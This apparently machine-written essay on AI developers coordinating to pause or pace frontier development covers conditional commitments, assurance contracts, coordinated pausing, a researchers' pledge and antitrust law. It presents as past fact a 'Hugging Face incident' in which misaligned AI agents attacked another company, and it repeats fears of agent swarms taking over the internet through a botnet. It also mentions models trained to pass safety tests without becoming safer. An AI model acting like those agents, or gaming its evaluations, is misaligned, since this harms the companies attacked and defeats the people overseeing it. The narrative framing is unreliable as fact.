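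The training pauses that OpenAI announced afterwards did not depend on rivals. After its two-week pause in August, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in a 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They complained that OpenAI was making such decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

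By the end of November, no public conditional offer to slow down had led to a joint pause. The short August pause fits the argument that a developer acting alone will keep its sacrifices small. But a developer whose own agents have just attacked another company may have enough reason to stop for a while, whatever its rivals do.

### Amodei's plan of 12 September

Amodei gave two reasons for his September essay. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened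 to it.

Amodei then proposed three steps. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, pointed out that only the first is a promise and the other two are requests. In the first, Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, which Vonk describes as a desk, a badge and a laptop. The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety practices and kept its commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

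The second step asks companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support because competition law may prohibit it. The third step asks the United States and other democracies to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, but the newspaper objects that this requires "a speedometer nobody has built".

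The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes a passage in which Amodei called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method of pacing, because it would also cover companies unwilling to cooperate. He was not simply offering to match his rivals by waiting until all of them agreed and then slowing down. One refusal is enough to keep the other companies racing under a voluntary scheme that needs everyone's consent, but not under a law.

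### What the rivals replied

Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that by that evening the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", as the news agency ANI reported. Alberto lists Hassabis among the supporters in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had argued the opposite two days earlier. The American and Chinese governments reacted with hostility.

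Agreeing that frontier AI development needs pacing doesn't commit anyone to a particular speed. Musk, for instance, didn't say in his three words whether xAI would accept a limit if OpenAI and Anthropic did, or whether it would want Google and Meta to accept one first. Altman also made a more definite pledge that OpenAI would let in embedded evaluators, as Anthropic had promised to do.

This pledge is the clearest case so far of one developer matching another's commitment. Anthropic had not made its own promise conditional, so OpenAI could have left Anthropic to bear the burden and embarrassment of outside scrutiny alone, as a rival would in the prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's decision to match the promise suggests either that evaluators are a small burden compared with a slowdown or that OpenAI had its own reasons to want them after the Hugging Face incident.

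Amodei has a general explanation for why rivals copy good practices, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. Even if Amodei is right, recruits can reward only practices that they can see and that a rival can adopt without falling behind, and a six-month halt in training is much harder to copy.

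Both companies have partly carried out the pledge. Amodei reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. An opinion article in The American Conservative, hostile to his plan, says that Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture for this work for $1 billion over five years. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in but says that neither gives them the full employee-like access it promised. He attributes this to the companies' wish to protect their intellectual property, which makes access expensive and annoying to arrange even for a company with nothing else to hide.

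The choice of evaluators is also disputed. The American Conservative argues that METR has indirect ties to Anthropic. METR is the research group that investigated the Hugging Face incident, and Amodei named it as a possible evaluator. It says it takes no money from AI companies, but the article claims that part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker co-founded by Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. These ties are weak evidence that METR is biased. Accenture's position looks more awkward, because it would reportedly receive about $200 million a year from the company it is supposed to watch.

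### The statements of 30 November

By November, Amodei had turned his plan into five principles for legislation, and Anthropic had begun applying some of them to itself. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, describes both the principles and the voluntary measures. Besides what the table lists, Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments whenever a company starts training a frontier model, starts using it internally, or releases it.

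| Measure | What Anthropic does alone | What waits for others |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Works with them already | A legal duty for every frontier company |
| Wait before a new frontier model helps to improve its successors | 14 days, as an experiment | 60 to 90 days by law, which a regulator could extend |
| Training of new models | Starts pretraining its next model at least six weeks late | Power for the authorities to block training or deployment when safeguards do not match a model's capability |
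| Limits on the rate of progress in democratic countries | No separate promise | Agreement between companies, with government support |
| Limits that include China | No separate promise | Agreement between governments |

Anthropic says it will delay pretraining further if its security and safety work is not good enough by January. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continue. The delay differs from OpenAI's pauses in that Amodei described it as a precaution rather than a response to a particular security incident (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

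In June, Anthropic estimated that the length of the tasks AI models can reliably complete was doubling every four months. If that trend holds, a rival that kept going while Anthropic stopped all work would have models that could handle tasks roughly 8 percent longer than Anthropic's could after 14 days, 27 percent longer after six weeks, and 67 percent longer after the 90 days that Amodei wants from everyone. The first two figures probably overstate what Anthropic would give up, since much of its work continues during the wait. The third helps explain why Amodei would ask for a long wait only if the law required it.

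Anthropic's leaders have become less clear about their position on a full pause. In June the company wanted the world to have the option of pausing. In November Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable, although he added that if Anthropic ever came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". These positions are compatible, because someone can want the option to pause without wanting to use it now. But a rival still cannot tell whether Anthropic would join a pause if everyone else were willing.

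Mowshowitz, repeating a request from the writer Scott Alexander, asks Amodei to say whether he thinks an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone relevant. If Amodei thinks it would be bad even then, Mowshowitz wants him to admit that the behaviour of rivals isn't his main objection. The hunger strikers wanted something similar from Hassabis.

OpenAI's statement came out a few hours after Amodei's essay. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. Shared standards would keep more cautious developers from being at a disadvantage. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026),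 Altman called this "a high-level idea" and wrote that "the details will matter a lot".

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should lie, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to those that did not. OpenAI also does not give governments a specific role. The two companies therefore differ on who should decide. Amodei wants a law, while Altman and Brockman rely on standards that developers agree among themselves.

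OpenAI proposed a way to measure progress, which earlier talk of pacing had lacked. It suggested using perplexity, alongside other tests, to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as unsure of the next word as someone choosing among ten equally likely words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that the measure is difficult to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. OpenAI still decided to publish these commercially sensitive figures over time, without waiting for rivals to publish theirs. Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common measure.

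Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. They called this a commitment every frontier developer should be willing to make. The commitment does not depend on what rivals do. However, it would apply only if OpenAI concluded that its own project would give up that control, and the statement includes no test for deciding this.

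### Do these offers cost anything?

Game theorists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the June proposal was "a genuine call to slow down". He thinks Amodei wants to keep going at full speed. An offer that depends on every rival agreeing would suit someone who wants that, because a single refusal would release him and he could blame whoever refused.

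Non-binding announcements carry some information when the speaker has no reason to lie. Developers do have a reason, even in the favourable case where each would prefer a joint pause to racing alone. Suppose again that a joint pause is worth 3 to each developer, racing alone 2, a joint race 1 and pausing alone 0. A developer that intends to race because it does not trust the other gets 2 rather than 1 if it persuades the other to pause. It would therefore announce that it was willing to pause whether it meant to or not, so its rival learns little from the announcement alone.

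Critics add that Anthropic's timing served its investors. A warning that a product may soon be too powerful to control can also advertise that product. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the June proposal came days after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Anthropic was still preparing the sale when Amodei's first essay appeared in September. According to Tech Trenches, the shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before the second essay.

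The timing is weaker evidence than the critics think, because Anthropic was either preparing to sell shares or had just done so from June to November, and anything it said about slowing down in those months would have looked suspicious. The share price is also weak evidence. The shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay became news, but an index provider was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy.

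Tech Trenches has better evidence in Anthropic's filing for the share sale. On 26 October the company told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". It listed the delay among its business risks and warned that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors and reduce revenue. A month later Amodei presented the delay as part of a safety programme. The blog's criticism that Anthropic described the same delay differently to two audiences is fair, but the filing also makes the delay more believable, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. For that reason even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic rescheduled something.

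The filing cannot show how much Anthropic lost by the delay. Outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see when training starts. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models ten days before its shares began trading. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back another model, Mythos, from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, Anthropic has already made a larger sacrifice alone than the one it announced in November, but the estimate is his own.

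Other critics accept that Anthropic may want a slowdown, but suspect that this is because it is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning that competition. The American Conservative predicts an "AI cartel", in which rules that only large companies can afford would keep newcomers out. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries tend to acquire regulation for their own benefit. Amodei gave these critics some support when he wrote that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", which companies or countries that are behind may read as a proposal that they stay behind.

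This objection is strong against some of Amodei's proposals and weak against others. Audits and evaluators cost a small company roughly as much as a large one, so they burden the small one more, although Amodei would require them only of companies at or near the frontier. The waiting period would instead burden the leader more, because it applies to models that greatly advance the state of the art, which the leader is most likely to build. A company catching up could keep going. Amodei also opposes two things that an established company would normally want from regulation. He would let states set stricter rules than the federal government in most areas, and he would keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness even when they had complied with the law. Mowshowitz, who is usually critical of Anthropic, strongly agrees with him on both.

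### The value of a stated condition

Defenders of conditional offers can reply that by stating a condition, a company lets others know what would be enough for it to act. If Anthropic said that it would stop training once OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had stopped, each of those companies would know what its agreement could achieve, and a government would know whom it had to persuade. Anthropic would also find it harder to refuse later, because once the four had stopped, it would have to keep its word or explain publicly why it would not.

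A conditional offer works only if its condition is precise enough for someone to meet. The June proposal required several well-resourced developers, a trigger and an overseer, none of which had been settled. No rival could have accepted it by doing any particular thing, so no refusal could have shown who stood in the way. Three months later Anthropic made a specific promise about evaluators. Altman knew exactly what he had to promise to match it, and OpenAI quickly made the same promise. However, a promise about evaluators demands much less of a developer than a pause, and that alone may explain why OpenAI matched this offer when no one had matched the June one.

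A precise condition also lets others see whether a developer is asking for something no rival could accept. A developer that offered to pause only if every company in the world stopped, including those that do not yet exist, would always have an excuse to continue. It would have a much weaker excuse if it asked only its three closest rivals to stop.

### What would make an offer costly to break

Suppose that a developer has promised to pause if its rival does, and that the rival has paused. In the prisoner's dilemma with which this subject began, it gets 3 by keeping its word and 4 by breaking it. Leaving aside any retaliation by the rival, a penalty above 1 would deter it if everyone were certain to find out. If there is only an even chance that anyone could prove the breach, the penalty must be above 2. If the prize for racing alone is 40, breaking the promise gains the developer 37, and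 with an even chance of proof the penalty must be above 74. In general:

penalty > gain from breaking the promise ÷ chance that others can prove it

A promise that nobody can check would need a very large penalty for breaking it, and a promise made in an essay on a chief executive's website carries hardly any. Anthropic could make its promise easier to check, with little effort, by telling its evaluators the planned date of each large training run in advance and letting them publish any change without its approval. That would answer the complaint that nobody saw the original November date. OpenAI could make its perplexity figures easier to check by letting evaluators run the code that produces them.

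Penalties for breaking a promise are harder to arrange. Companies can already be penalized for what they tell investors, but mainly for misleading them, so a company that promised in a filing to pause could probably change its mind later if it told investors. Employees could also penalize a company that abandoned a joint pause. If Amodei is right that recruits choose a company for its safety practices, it would lose some of the people it competes for, and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter shows that many of them want the industry to be able to slow down. Yet in February Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to pause, and it remained a leading developer, which suggests that a loss of reputation is not enough when a company can argue that circumstances have changed.

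Who can end a pause matters as much as the penalty. Tech Trenches says of Anthropic's November delay that it "drops the rivals and keeps the exit", since Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to resume. A developer that made a conditional offer would keep the same exit if it could also judge whether its rivals had complied. It would bind itself much more firmly if it left that judgement to evaluators it could not dismiss, or to a regulator with the power to block a training run. Amodei has asked for such a regulator, but his support requires Anthropic to give up very little until a law creates one.

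## Turning separate promises into a joint pause

Several developers can each sincerely promise to pause if the others do, and still none of them pauses. If OpenAI and Anthropic each wait for the other to stop first, both can continue development without breaking their promises.

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on threats to humanity's survival, called on all developers to stop training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no developer paused. Lawfare argues that none of them could be confident the others would pause too. Some may also have thought the danger too small to justify stopping.

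Whether separate promises can produce a joint pause depends on their exact wording. If every developer promises to pause after the others have paused, a joint pause can never begin, because somebody has to go first. A promise to pause provided the others pause at the same moment makes a joint pause possible but doesn't guarantee it. Five developers that make this second promise all keep it whether they stop together or race together, so they need some way of getting from racing to stopping.

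### A common start date

The simplest way to turn separate promises into a joint pause is to set a date for every developer to stop. Fortune (2026) reported that AI companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that would hold every company to the same rules at the same time. With a shared date, no developer has to stop first, but without checks or penalties each would still be tempted to keep developing while the others paused.

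Advance notice also gives developers time to rush training before the pause. A company that knew training had to stop on 1 March could bring forward its largest run and finish it in February. The parties could prevent some of this by keeping the notice period short, or by applying the limits to every run that began after they signed.

### Contracts that bind once enough developers sign

An assurance contract is an agreement that binds nobody until a stated number of parties have signed. Some crowdfunding campaigns work this way, charging backers only if the project reaches its target. A developer can sign first without risking having to pause before enough rivals join.

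Suppose that the contract takes effect only if every developer signs, and that a court or auditor can enforce it. If any rival refuses, everyone races, as they would have without the contract. If all its rivals sign, a developer can bring about a joint pause by signing too, whereas refusing means that everyone races. Developers in a prisoner's dilemma prefer a joint pause to a joint race, so signing never leaves one worse off than refusing. However, any single developer can block the pause.

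A lower threshold makes a contract more likely to take effect. The table shows the probability of this for a contract among five developers, assuming that each decides independently and is equally likely to sign.

| Signatures needed | Chance if each signs with probability 0.9 | Chance if each signs with probability 0.7 | Developers that may stay outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 59% | 17% | None |
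| At least four | 92% | 53% | One |
| At least three | 99% | 84% | Two |

If each developer has a 0.9 probability of signing, requiring four signatures instead of five raises the chance of success by 33 percentage points, but in all of those additional cases one developer continues development. Four companies might safely pause for a few months if the fifth is a year behind, but if the fifth is the leader, the pause extends its lead. A contract could instead require the two most advanced developers and any two of the other three. The chance of success would then be 79 percent, and any developer that didn't sign would be one of the three that were behind.

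The calculation makes the lower thresholds look better than they are, because it assumes that the threshold does not affect anyone's willingness to sign. A developer cannot profit from holding out when all five must sign, but when four are enough, it may hope that the other four will sign and leave it free to race. If two developers reason this way, only three sign and the contract fails.

Developers are also unlikely to decide independently, since they face the same investors, governments and news. If they always made the same choice, and signed with probability 0.9, both rules would succeed 90 percent of the time, so the lower threshold would not improve the chance of success.

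### Small steps in turn

Developers could also take turns pausing in steps small enough that nobody loses much by going first. One might delay a training run by a week, wait for its rival to do the same, and then delay by another week. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a developer that pauses alone gets a payoff 1 lower than if both race. If it could divide the pause into ten equal steps, it would risk only about 0.1 before finding out whether its rival would follow.

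Laboratory experiments give this approach some support. *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* (2023) cites experiments in which people contributed more to a common project when they decided one after another than when they decided at once. Some of these projects paid out only if contributions reached a threshold, much like an assurance contract.

*Efficient Public Good Provision Between and Within Groups* (2023) offers a theory of why contributing in turn can work even among selfish players. Groups contribute one after another, and each believes that evidence of its full contribution will encourage later groups. Since one defector would spoil that evidence, every member's choice matters. The argument requires that no group knows it is the last, because the last has nobody left to encourage. A handful of AI companies would know who had yet to move, so the last would know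 it was last. The threat of future racing, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, might still keep them cooperating.

Moving in small steps is slow, and some decisions are hard to split into steps. A company can delay a training run by a week, but it cannot partly release a model's weights to the public. Each company must also be able to see that the other has taken its step.

### Experiments with conditional promises

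In an ordinary assurance contract, the drafter sets the threshold. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) studies a way to provide a public good in which each participant sets their own threshold. A public good benefits everyone in a group whether or not they helped to provide it, as a lower risk from AI would. Each participant states how many people must contribute before they will. The mechanism then finds the largest set of participants whose conditions can all be met together, and those participants contribute.

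If each of five players agrees to contribute only if the other four do, every condition is satisfied both when everyone contributes and when no one does. The rule resolves this deadlock by selecting the outcome in which everyone contributes.

*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) describes a laboratory test in which 195 participants, mostly students, played in fixed groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, a player had 10 points to keep or put into a common project, and each contribution of 10 points gave 6 points to every member of the group. A player who held back while the other four contributed earned 34 points. If all five contributed, each earned 30, and if nobody did, each kept 10. A player who contributed alone ended with 6. These payoffs rank in the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma.

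Some groups could make conditional offers, while others could only choose whether to contribute. In the last ten rounds, players with conditional offers contributed about 93 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for players without them. In a harder version, each player had a 20 percent chance of gaining nothing from the project, and nobody knew who else was in that position. Among those who did stand to gain, the rates were 81 percent with conditional offers and 53 percent without.

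A group can still get stuck at zero contributions. Reischmann (2015), in *Essays on the Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision*, acknowledges that one player's conditional offer changes nothing if all the others refuse outright. But the player loses nothing by making the offer, so players can keep making offers until enough of them match. Reischmann also points out that a project with a fixed threshold can fail because the organiser set it too high, whereas the threshold in this mechanism adjusts to what participants will accept.

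For example, three of five AI developers might each agree to pause if at least three others did. The fourth might pause only if all four others did, and the fifth might refuse altogether. Nobody would pause. If the fourth developer lowered its demand to three others, the first four would all pause at once. A neutral body that collected these offers in confidence could tell the fourth developer that this change would trigger the pause.

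The experiment gives some reason to think conditional offers can break the deadlock, but little evidence about whether companies would keep their promises, because a computer carried out every promise automatically. Developers would need an auditor or regulator with the power to enforce theirs. The players also had 20 attempts in which to learn, and AI companies will not have that many at a joint pause. In the early rounds, the groups with conditional offers did about as well as the others, and the advantage appeared only later.

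The experiment's measure of success is another problem. Reischmann counts an outcome with four contributors and one holdout as efficient, because nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. The four earn 24 points each and the holdout earns 34. In an AI race, the holdout might be building the very model that the others paused to avoid, and the others would then gain much less than the four contributors did in the experiment. Reischmann considers a fixed threshold better suited to goods that have value only once contributions reach a certain level, and a pause may be one of these.

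When group members did not know who stood to gain, cooperation fell sharply toward the final rounds in groups with conditional offers, even more than in groups without them. Some groups had not settled into a stable pattern, and when more than one player tried to hold back, contributions usually collapsed completely. Developers might behave the same way near the end of the AI race if they expect it to have a decisive finish.

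A follow-up experiment let players choose how much to contribute, which is closer to pacing than to a complete pause. In *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (2019), Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos let players offer a certain amount if the group's total reached a certain level. When players knew what the project was worth to the others, almost 80 percent of outcomes were efficient. When they did not, people who contributed unconditionally did as well as those who made conditional offers, according to the version published under the same title in 2022. Rival AI companies do not know how much the others fear a disaster or expect to gain from winning, so this weaker result is probably the better guide.

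### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, of GovAI, avoid the question of who goes first by making a failed safety test the signal for everyone to stop. *Coordinated Pausing*, which they wrote in 2023, has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses the development and deployment of similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
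3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause the same kinds of work.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls.
5. Work resumes once the developers reach a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the threshold for pausing.

The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power to stop and restart work.

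| Version | Who checks compliance | How other developers find out | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and public pressure | From published results | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | The developers, who can claim contractual penalties | From the developer whose model failed | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that works for all of them | From the auditor | The auditor |
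| Legal requirement | A regulator | From the regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least and think the law should eventually require pausing. Until then, they favour a mutual auditor as the best compromise between what would work and what developers might accept. They also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could require its members to commit to pausing. John Schulman, an AI researcher quoted by The Decoder, would likewise prefer companies to work out how to coordinate before the United States government intervenes.

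Coordinated pausing could ease the problem that Karnofsky saw in Anthropic's old policy, which gave staff a reason to play down a dangerous result. A developer that reports such a result is at less of a disadvantage if its closest rivals pause too. But in the voluntary version, nothing obliges them to.

Alaga and Schuett discuss many weaknesses of their proposal, including possible conflict with competition law. A developer could break its contract and pay the penalty, so they suggest making penalties large and tying them to revenue. It could also train its models to pass the tests without making them safer, though auditors could make this harder by keeping some tests secret. The model it releases may also differ from the one the auditors examined.

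Because one failure stops everyone, a company could dishonestly trigger a pause, either to hold its rivals back if it leads or to catch up if it is behind. Developers could also trigger a pause by mistake. If each of five developers had an independent 5 percent chance every year of wrongly failing a harmless model, the industry would face a needless pause in about 23 percent of years. A stricter standard for failing a model would reduce these false alarms but let through more models that are dangerous. Alaga and Schuett leave open where to set that standard and which models count as "similar" enough for rivals to pause, and much of the disagreement between real companies would be about these two questions.

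A pause may also achieve less than it appears to. Developers could keep improving their methods on smaller models, then advance suddenly when the restrictions ended. Even safety research during the pause could add to that advance, because some safety techniques make models more capable. Alaga and Schuett propose limiting the data and computing power available for such research. They concede that their scheme is untested and that the case for its benefits rests mainly on plausibility.

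OpenAI's training pauses after the Hugging Face break-in resemble the second step, but the third step did not follow. Other developers had no agreement specifying which of their own models were similar or what they should do about them.

### The researchers' pledge

Employees could try to stop the race without waiting for their companies to agree. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, the May 2026 proposal, suggests that individual researchers pledge to stop working on more capable models for at least *K* months once at least *N* employees of each frontier developer have signed. A researcher could keep the pledge by taking a holiday or unpaid leave, walking out, or doing only safety research at work. The proposal was inspired by synthetic biologists who agreed to halt their work on "mirror life" because it could cause a catastrophe.

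The proposal leaves *N* and *K* open. Researchers would first answer a survey about which version, if any, they would sign. The provisional list of employers is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The proposal is an assurance contract with a demanding threshold, because too few signatures at any one of the seven companies would prevent the stoppage. If each company independently had a 90 percent chance of producing enough signatures, the chance that all seven would do so is 48 percent. A small *N* would make success more likely, but a company could more easily carry on without the people who left.

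The pledge also makes it hard to protect signatories' anonymity. The organisers must check that signatories work where they claim to, and the obvious way is through their work email, which employers may be able to monitor. The author knows of no way to check without risk. The website would publish the number of signatures at each company but hide the companies' names. That offers some protection, but it prevents supporters from seeing which company is holding up the stoppage and focusing their efforts there.

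Secrecy would also make it harder for researchers to trust each other. If they cannot see who has signed, they have to rely on the organisers' count before risking their jobs. Publishing the names, however, would let employers pressure or dismiss signatories before the threshold is reached. As a compromise, a trusted outside body could check the names and release them only when the stoppage began. Even then, because the pledge carries no penalty, a researcher might decide that one more person on strike makes little difference and go back to work.

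Researchers who walk out against their managers' wishes may lose their jobs, and those in the United States on H-1B work visas would then have 60 days to find another sponsor. Researchers in China may face closer government scrutiny and consequences beyond dismissal. Some people at AI companies would also refuse to join because they think their own work is harmless or that the benefits of AI outweigh the danger.

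A reader also objected that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author replied that companies still need their researchers, but accepted that the period when a walkout would have a major effect may be ending. If AI systems take over more of the research, a strike will slow it less. The same reader estimated that the less trustworthy developers were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long stoppage would have to include them.

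The author expects the pledge to help even if the stoppage never happens, because many signatures would show governments how worried researchers are, and a low number would show that the industry cannot regulate itself. But a low number would be weak evidence of that, since people might refuse to sign because they fear for their jobs or visas or disagree about the risk. A survey that asked for their reasons would be more informative than the number of signatures.

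### How a pause ends and who decides

Developers will hesitate to join a pause if they cannot tell when it will end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines this problem for a hypothetical agreement between the NATO countries and China that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model. The cap rises when a "relaxation condition" is met, and the agreement ends when a "termination condition" is met. Raising the cap in stages could also reduce the sudden leap in capability that Alaga and Schuett fear.

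Finke surveyed earlier arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none set out criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most dealt instead with states that wanted to leave early. He therefore compares possible conditions for ending an AI treaty by how accurately they reflect the danger, how easily the parties can verify them, and how much freedom they leave each state. He gives precedent the least weight.

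| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Freedom for states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Progress in preparing for the risks | High | Medium | Medium |

A fixed date for ending the pause is easy to verify, but it may arrive before anyone has made AI safer, and developers can spend the time preparing to race again. The absence of incidents is weak evidence that resuming is safe, because it concerns the models people are already allowed to use, not the stronger ones that would follow. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could also cause an incident on purpose.

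Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for ending a pause, but it is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes a system that paid testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours. None of them obtained harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A pause that ended because of the first result would have ended too soon.

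Finke recommends that states adopt the limits for five years and decide later on the conditions for relaxing them. The states would set up a new organisation to propose these conditions, which the parties would have to approve. If the parties could not agree by the end of the five years, they could extend the limits for another two years or let the agreement end.

Under this plan, the limits lapse unless the parties agree to keep them. If an extension needed the consent of all five members, and each independently supported it with probability 0.9, the limits would lapse 41 percent of the time. If the limits instead continued until all five agreed to lift them, one cautious member could prolong the pause indefinitely, which would make developers less willing to join. Finke suggests that the agreement of a chosen group of signatories might be enough, which would weaken the veto under either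 default.

Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, mainly in case a country outside the agreement began to catch up. The withdrawing state would have to give four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. The signatories could then respond before the outsider finished building. If no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave the clause out.

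Companies might want a much shorter pause than five years, but they would face the same choices. They would also have to decide whether one company's withdrawal would release the others. If exactly four companies signed a contract that needed four signatures to take effect, one withdrawal would leave it below the original threshold. Releasing the other three immediately would restart the race, while holding them to the pause would let the departing company pull ahead. A notice period would give the three time to renegotiate before the fourth resumed training.

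## Whether competitors may lawfully agree to slow down

Any joint pause requires competing companies to agree to hold back products, which competition law generally forbids. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court has long read this as a ban on unreasonable restraints. Agreements among rivals to produce less are among the clearest examples, because they leave customers with fewer products and higher prices. A pause would delay new models and restrict innovation, which is largely how AI developers compete.

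Customers who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses. Suppose ten million subscribers sued over an agreed six-month pause, and a court found that the pause had made each subscription worth $2 a month less. Their loss would be $120 million and the award $360 million, and they could collect all of it from any one of the developers. Courts also generally refuse to enforce contracts that break antitrust law, so a developer that broke an illegal pausing contract would escape the contract's penalties for doing so.

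### Automatic illegality or a weighing of harms and benefits

Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever the companies' reasons. These include price-fixing and "naked" limits on output, whose only purpose is to restrict competition. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Which standard a court applied to an agreement to pause AI development would probably decide the case.

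Courts are more likely to apply the rule of reason to a limit on output if it is part of a wider project that needs it. The American law firm Holland & Knight contrasts an agreement that "we will collectively slow capability development" with one in which companies invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable. A court would view the joint research much more favorably. But companies that remain free to set their own timetables have promised their rivals nothing about their speed, so such an agreement would not serve the purpose of a conditional commitment.

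A good cause does not make a naked restraint of trade lawful. Holland & Knight cites a 1990 Supreme Court decision about lawyers in Washington, D.C., who refused to take new cases defending poor clients until the city raised their pay. The lawyers argued that higher pay would improve their clients' defence, but the Court held the boycott illegal per se.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a justification for an agreement to slow down. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, a Lawfare article by Felstead (2026), discusses a 1978 case about an engineers' association that banned competitive bidding, arguing that competing on price would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for customers. Felstead thinks a court might treat an AI pause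 more charitably, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years in court to find out whether it would.

He also quotes the Court's statement, from a 1984 case on televised college football, that agreements to limit output are ordinarily illegal per se. The Court instead applied the rule of reason in that case, because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some rules, but it still struck down the limits. AI developers would find it harder to argue for the rule of reason on that ground, since each can build and sell models without its rivals' help.

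### What counts as an agreement

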